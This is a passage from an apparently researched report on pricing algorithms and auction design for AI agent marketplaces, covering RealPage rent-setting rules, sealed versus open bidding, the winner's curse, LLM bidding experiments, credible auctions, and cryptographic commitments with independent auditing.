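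US states and cities have also passed rules. Melville (2025) found that more than half of the states had introduced bills on algorithmic rent-setting, including bills to ban it outright, ban the use of competitors' private data, or change antitrust law. California's AB 325 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It covers algorithms that two or more firms share and that use competitors' data, whether or not the data are public.

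Philadelphia, by contrast, bans software that collects landlords' private data on rents, supply and occupancy and recommends rents, according to Ballard Spahr (2025). RealPage has challenged a similar law in Berkeley, California, on free-speech grounds.

### Where these rules could backfire

The former safe harbor looks weakest in light of Sugaya and Wolitzky's work on privacy. It treated data as safe when a third party collected them and returned only totals, an arrangement the plasterboard and copper cartels set up for themselves. Totals make it harder to identify a firm that cheats, but in a market divided by territory they may also keep members from seeing where cheating would be profitable.

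The ban on geographic effects below the state level could have a similar drawback if landlords had divided up cities among themselves. But RealPage's clients often compete in the same neighbourhood, so the theory of territorial cartels applies poorly to this case.

The case for banning disclosure of current private data is stronger in the model of an intermediary that knows demand. In the two-seller example with a discount factor of 0.55, buyers gain 9.3 on average when the intermediary reveals demand selectively and 10.0 when it can reveal nothing. When sellers are patient enough to collude fully, buyers gain 8.5 if the sellers know demand and 10.0 if they don't. The ban hurts buyers only if the intermediary had been revealing everything to impatient sellers, which an intermediary working for the sellers would have no reason to do. In that case, buyers' gain falls from 19.5 to 10.0.

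Wang and Ye warn that restricting shared information may strengthen collusion, because their patient agents earned the most when they received no demand reports. This is a reason to test such a rule before adopting it. But the experiment withheld only information about demand, and the agents always saw each other's previous prices, so it does not show what would happen if a law also kept competitors' private prices out of the software, as the RealPage settlement does.

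The economist Joseph Harrington objects more broadly, in Wang and Ye's summary, that the harm does not come from shared data. A pricing service could also raise prices through the rule it applies to all its clients. McQuade (2025), by contrast, proposes that lawmakers restrict the use of private data in third-party algorithms.

A service could even raise its clients' prices without sharing any data between them, by making their price tests coincide, as happened by accident in Hansen and colleagues' simulations. It could raise and lower two clients' prices at the same time, estimate each client's demand from that client's sales alone, and recommend the monopoly price to both.

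Critics of the RealPage settlement have raised this kind of concern. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the terms would stop the company from setting common pricing rules. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, told Common Dreams that "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing".

The settlement partly meets this objection by requiring RealPage to remove features that aligned rents or limited rent cuts. This requirement is supported by Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, in which colluders can sustain higher prices when recommendations are harder to override. California's law also covers shared algorithms that use only public data, but a violation still requires an agreement or coercion.

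An agent marketplace that offers pricing advice could be in RealPage's position even if it never shows one seller's data to another. It could reduce the risk by generating each seller's advice separately, testing different sellers' prices at different times, and making recommendations as easy to reject as to accept. If it publishes demand figures, it should set the schedule and level of detail in advance, so it cannot give precise figures in slow weeks and vague ones in busy weeks. An auditor could check both the advice and the published figures for that pattern.

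## What secrecy costs in efficiency and trust

A single auction can be efficient even when bids are hidden, meaning that the item goes to the bidder that values it most. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) describes a sealed first-price auction with two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, each bids half its value, so the bidder with the higher value always wins. With $n$ such bidders, each bids $(n-1)/n$ of its value, and the auction is still efficient.

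That result assumes that bidders are similar, know what the item is worth to them and want only one item. It also assumes that the operator runs the auction honestly. If any of these assumptions fails, secrecy can reduce efficiency or trust.

### A weak bidder against a strong one

Suppose that a weak bidder's value is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and a strong bidder's between 0 and 2. Roughgarden and colleagues give the equilibrium bids in a sealed first-price auction, which William Vickrey found in 1961:

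$$b_{\text{weak}}(v) = \frac{4}{3v}\left(1-\sqrt{1-\tfrac{3}{4}v^2}\right), \qquad b_{\text{strong}}(v) = \frac{4}{3v}\left(\sqrt{1+\tfrac{3}{4}v^2}-1\right).$$

Both bidders bid between 0 and 2/3. The weak bidder faces tougher competition, so it bids closer to its value. It bids 0.5 when its value is about 0.84, while the strong bidder bids 0.5 when its value is about 1.23. A strong bidder with a value of 1.2 therefore bids slightly under 0.5 and loses to a weak bidder with a value of only 0.84.

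The formulas imply that the weak bidder wins a third of the auctions, although it has the higher value in only a quarter of them. The bidder with the lower value wins one auction in 12, which wastes about 1.9% of the value the auction could have created. A second-price or ascending auction would waste nothing, because each bidder would bid up to its value. But the seller would receive an average of 0.42 instead of 0.46, so a platform that takes a share of the sale price would earn more from the less efficient format.

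The waste can be larger with other bidders, but Jin and Lu (2022) prove in *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* that no equilibrium of a first-price auction for one item loses more than 13.53% of the attainable value, as long as bidders' values are independent. In the worst case, one bidder with a fixed high value faces very many weak bidders. Each has almost no chance of winning, but together they win often enough to cause the loss. A marketplace with one dominant firm and many small ones is closer to this case than to the two-bidder example.

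Learning agents may never reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden and colleagues describe a weaker guarantee, that the auction achieves at least 63% of the attainable value. This guarantee also covers agents that do about as well over time as they would have with the best fixed strategy. The Q-learning agents that bid an average of 0.24 for an item worth 1 probably did not meet this condition, since they would have earned more by consistently bidding slightly above their rival's usual bid.

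Similar owners' agents can also bid differently because they run on different models. In Shah and colleagues' sealed first-price auctions, when Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't make the predicted bid, it bid too much 98% of the time. When Llama-3-8B didn't, it bid too little 82% of the time. The researchers ran each model separately, but in a marketplace that mixed them, a Llama agent could lose to a Claude agent whose owner valued the item less.

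Agents make fewer of these mistakes in ascending auctions, but an operator can get some of the benefit without opening the bidding. Shah and colleagues told agents in a sealed second-price auction to think of their bid as the price at which they would drop out of an imaginary ascending auction. This wording cut Gemma-3-27B's average error from 26.3% to 13.5% and also helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It didn't help Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already bidding close to its true value.

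### When nobody knows what the item is worth

A bidder has a private value for an item when what they would pay does not depend on what others would pay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) gives the example of a charity dinner with a celebrity. An oil field has a common value because it holds the same oil whoever wins it, though each bidder has its own estimate of how much there is. Most real auctions involve both kinds of value, according to the Academy's scientific background to the 2020 economics prize.

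The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, and it may then find that it has paid too much. This is the winner's curse. Suppose $n$ bidders' estimates are evenly spread up to $\varepsilon$ above and below the true value. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}\,\varepsilon.$$

If an oil field is worth $10 million and estimates can be wrong by up to $4 million, the highest of three estimates averages $12 million, and the highest of seven averages $13 million. Bidders therefore need to know roughly how many rivals they have to correct for the winner's curse. But the ring members Marshall and Marx describe could use an exact list of bidder IDs to detect a partner who has registered twice, so an operator might instead publish a range for the number of bidders.

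In an ascending auction, bidders can also learn from one another. A company whose survey suggests a value of $12 million sees the prices at which others drop out and can infer what their surveys found. In a sealed auction, it must bid without this information. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) showed that when bidders' information is related in this way, ascending auctions produce higher average prices than sealed second-price auctions. Sealed second-price auctions in turn produce higher average prices than sealed first-price auctions if bidders do not mind risk.

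According to the linkage principle, a bidder profits from private information, but profits less when the price it pays also depends on what its rivals know. In a first-price auction, the winner pays a price based only on its own information. In a second-price auction, the price also reflects the runner-up's estimate, and in an ascending auction it reflects the estimates of everyone who dropped out earlier.

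This argument for open bidding is weak when there are only two bidders, because the auction ends as soon as one drops out and the other learns nothing in time to use it. With more bidders, the operator can show the prices at which bidders leave without their names or IDs. Milgrom and Weber also assume that bidders compete and are alike. A bidding ring could wipe out the extra revenue. In the example of the weak and strong bidders, the sealed first-price auction raised more money.

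Experienced bidders seem to cope with the winner's curse fairly well. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter compared bids for offshore oil tracts with what the tracts turned out to be worth and found that the bids were consistent with Milgrom and Weber's model. LLM agents did worse in an experiment by Shah and colleagues, which auctioned an item worth between 20 and 29 to GPT-4o agents whose estimates could be wrong by up to 20 in either direction.

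| Number of bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Winners that made a profit | Winner's average profit, second-price | Winners that made a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

An agent that always bid 20 could not have lost money. GPT-5-mini was almost perfect when agents knew their own values, but in first-price auctions of this kind it deviated from the theoretical benchmark by 30%, which is half of GPT-4o's deviation but still large.

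Milgrom and Weber found a way to reduce the problem that does not involve rivals' bids. In their model, a seller can raise the expected price by always publishing expert appraisals of what it is selling. In the freight marketplace, where the carrier that most underestimates its costs tends to win, the platform could publish each load's exact weight and the usual waiting time at the dock. Publishing such data might also hinder a ring like the Kumatori contractors', which withheld project plans from its own members, apparently to discourage undercutting.

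### Licences and loads that belong together

A spectrum licence for one city is often worth more to a phone company that also wins the surrounding area. Its value may also depend on who wins the licence next door. If the neighbour uses compatible equipment, for example, each company can serve the other's customers when they travel. Bidders can therefore better judge what a licence is worth to them when they can see who holds the leading bids for neighbouring licences, so the small carriers that opposed the FCC's anonymity rules had a legitimate reason to object.

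The freight marketplace has a similar problem with return trips. Suppose it costs a carrier $1,500 to take one load from Chicago to Dallas and drive back empty, or $1,700 to carry loads in both directions. If the platform sells the two loads in separate sealed auctions at the same time, the carrier could bid $850 for each, but it would lose $650 if it won only one. If every carrier avoids that risk by bidding $1,500 per load, two trucks may each drive one way empty, at a total cost of $3,000.

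Open bidding would let a carrier see how it was doing on one load before committing to the other. The platform could instead keep the bids sealed and let carriers make a single offer of $1,700 for the pair, but it would need to limit which combinations it accepts. Roughgarden and colleagues point out that a bidder that can bid separately on every combination of $m$ items may have to make about $2^m$ bids. For 20 loads, that is more than a million. Those loads form only 190 pairs, most of which would not make a sensible round trip.

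Their 63% guarantee also covers items that a seller auctions separately, but only if an extra item is worth no more to a bidder that already has others than to one that has none. Return loads break this condition, so in markets that include them, a platform that hides bids and doesn't accept offers for combinations could waste far more than the 1.9% in the earlier example.

### Worse matches in advertising

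Platforms that sell advertising have information about each viewer that helps advertisers decide which ad to show. Many advertisers bid through an agency, which may enter only one client in an auction so that its clients do not bid up the price against each other. *Agency Bidding in Online Advertising* (Choi and Sayedi, 2023) cites estimates that agencies are involved in up to 75% of the ads on Google search, and that agency mergers between 2014 and 2017 lowered Google's search revenue by 11%. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2017) analyses how agency bidding can reduce efficiency as well as revenue.

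A platform can make this coordination harder by withholding its data. Choi and Sayedi give an example in which a man searches for shoes and three sellers want to show him an ad. The platform ranks each ad by its bid per click times the chance of a click.

| Seller | Bids through | Bid per click | Chance that he clicks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's shoes | Agency | $3 | 90% | $2.70 |
| Women's shoes | Agency | $4 | 10% | $0.40 |
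| Unisex shoes | Itself | $2 | 50% | $1.00 |

If the platform reveals that the searcher is a man, the agency enters the men's shoes, which win and bring in $1.00 on average. If it does not, the agency enters its highest bidder, the women's shoes. These lose to the unisex shoes, and the platform earns only $0.40. The searcher also sees a less suitable ad.

Withholding data can still benefit the platform because it makes the agency less useful to its clients. In the paper's model, each of three advertisers has an ad that is equally likely to have a high or a low chance of a click. If all three use the agency, an informed agency can enter a high-chance ad seven times in eight, while an uninformed one has to choose at random and enters one half the time. An advertiser that does not want to be left out by chance may bid for itself, which brings back some competition.

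In the 2023 version of the model, the platform gains from withholding data only if bidding directly costs an advertiser less than 1/66 of the value of a click and the two possible click rates are no further apart than about 45% and 55%. When the data matter more, bad matches cost the platform more than it gains from weakening the agency. The published version, *Agency Market Power and Information Disclosure in Online Advertising*, also concludes that platforms should withhold low-value data and disclose high-value data.

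An AI company that runs bidding agents for several carriers could, much like an ad agency, hold some of those agents back from each auction. If a freight platform responded by hiding details of the loads, this evidence suggests it would be a mistake to hide any that strongly affect which carrier is suitable, such as whether the load needs refrigeration.

### Telling suppliers part of the truth

Buyers face a similar choice about how much suppliers should know about each other's costs. *Optimal Information Disclosure and Collusion* (Asseyer, 2016) models a buyer that needs a product from one of two suppliers. Everyone knows the first supplier's cost, but only the second supplier knows its own, and the buyer decides how much the first learns about it.

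A supplier can normally charge extra when the buyer does not know its cost. If one supplier has some idea of the other's cost, the buyer can learn the true cost more easily, but the suppliers can also collude more easily. Asseyer finds that the buyer does best by disclosing part of the information, and that neither supplier then earns anything extra from what it knows. A freight platform might tell carriers how many rivals have a truck near the pickup point without saying which ones or how near. Whether this is the right amount to disclose would depend on the market, and Asseyer's model has only two suppliers and one purchase.

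In later work, Asseyer considers a buyer that relies on an adviser instead. Honest advice about a supplier's costs lowers the price, so the supplier has a reason to bribe the adviser to exaggerate those costs. A buyer whose purchasing agent comes from the marketplace should likewise worry about advice it cannot check.

### When only the platform sees the bids

A bidder in a sealed auction has to trust whoever opens the bids. Suppose it bids $100 in a second-price auction, wins, and is told to pay $99. Another bidder may have offered $99, or the auctioneer may have made the figure up. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls this kind of cheating a safe deviation, because everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation.

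One auctioneer in Connecticut admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower. Some online advertising vendors raised their minimum prices after the bids came in. Publishing the final price would not stop an auctioneer from inventing a second-highest bid, because each losing bidder could believe that one of the others had made it.

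Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot gain from any safe deviation. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, which it knows, so the auctioneer cannot overstate the price. In an ascending auction, an auctioneer that invents a rival bid risks driving away the real bidder. They prove that no auction that maximises the seller's revenue can have all three of these properties: it is credible, it takes only one round, and every bidder does best by bidding its value. The proof assumes that only winners pay and that bidders have similar, independent values. The last column of the table adds the earlier results for bidding rings.

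| Format | Takes one round | Best to bid own value | Credible | A ring can hold within one auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed first-price | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sealed second-price | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An operator that chooses sealed first-price auctions to resist bidding rings also gives bidders a reason to trust it. However, this format makes bidding decisions harder, causes some inefficiency when bidders are unequal, and may increase collusion among Q-learning agents.

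Even a first-price auction is credible only if bidders know the seller's minimum price. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) studies sellers whose costs are private. After receiving a good bid, such a seller could pretend its costs are high and tell the next bidder that it will accept nothing lower. An ascending auction avoids this problem. A marketplace with sealed bids can also avoid it by announcing the reserve price to everyone before bidding starts.

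Credibility in this sense does not cover a platform that wants its own agents to win. Suppose the freight platform also runs trucks. If it sees that the lowest sealed offer is $900, its own carrier can offer $899. The losing carrier would see nothing unusual, and the shipper would pay a dollar less. But over time, other carriers would stop making their best offers, or leave.

A platform can also profit from its private market data by selling bidding services. Decarolis and colleagues find that platforms can use superior information in search auctions to raise their revenue significantly, at the expense of advertisers that bid independently. They also show why a platform would rather sell a bidding service than the data behind it. A platform that defends secrecy as a measure against collusion may therefore also have a financial reason to prefer it.

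### Commitments that bind the platform

Cryptography can stop a platform from changing or exploiting bids. In a commitment scheme, a bidder combines its bid $b$ with a secret random number $r$ to produce a code that it cannot later match to a different bid. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, mention one scheme in which the code is

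$$c = g^b h^r,$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public numbers and the multiplication follows special rules that make it very hard to work backwards. Every possible bid fits the code for some value of $r$, so the code by itself reveals nothing. To claim a different bid later, the bidder would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

A simple auction with commitments has four steps.

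1. Each bidder sends the platform its code.
2. The platform forwards all the codes to all bidders.
3. Each bidder reveals its bid and random number to the platform.
4. The platform forwards these to all bidders, who can check the codes and the result.

The basic scheme has a flaw that a platform with its own agents could exploit. If the platform multiplies a rival's code by $g^2$, it gets a valid code for a bid that is 2 higher, without knowing the rival's bid. Once the rival reveals its bid, the platform's agent can reveal its own. Adding digital signatures prevents this.

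Fake bidders are harder to deal with. Suppose the real bids in a second-price auction are $100 and $40, and the platform has secretly committed to fake bids of $50, $70, $90, $110 and $130. After seeing the real bids, it reveals the first three fake bids and pretends that the last two bidders have disappeared. The winner pays $90 instead of $40. Ferreira and Weinberg propose fining any bidder that does not reveal its bid and giving the money to the winner. With a fine of $30 per hidden bid, the platform would pay $60, more than the $50 it gained.

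When very high values are sufficiently rare, a large enough fine provably makes honesty the platform's best strategy. The auction then takes two rounds, and bidders can simply bid their values, so under these conditions cryptography gets around Akbarpour and Li's result. When extremely high values are more common, there may be no fine large enough.

The last step of this design shows every bid to every bidder, which is a drawback in a marketplace where collusion is a concern. Other cryptographic methods let participants compute a result together without revealing their inputs. Ferreira and Weinberg object that many of these methods work only if most participants are honest, and an online platform could register thousands of fake ones. These methods are also complex and usually need more than two rounds.

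### Showing the bids to an auditor

A more practical arrangement keeps the first three steps but sends the revealed bids to an independent auditor instead of competitors. Each bidder can check that its own code is on the published list. The auditor can check that the revealed bids match the codes, that the right bidder won at the right price, and that every bid came from a real owner. Competitors would learn how many bids there were, but no prices beyond those the marketplace already publishes.

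The auditor can check a random sample of auctions instead of all of them. If a platform cheats in 1% of its auctions, checking 300 gives the auditor a 95% chance ($1-0.99^{300}$) of finding at least one case. The commitments fix the bids before the platform knows which auctions the auditor will pick. Without them, the platform could alter the records for those auctions before handing them over.

The platform can also wait before releasing the records to an auditor. After a week, the auditor can still order refunds, and a leaked bid is less likely to be useful to competitors. A year's delay would be too long for most bidders that had lost business to the platform's own agents. If the auditor also has the owners' real names, it can use the same records to look for carriers that take turns winning.
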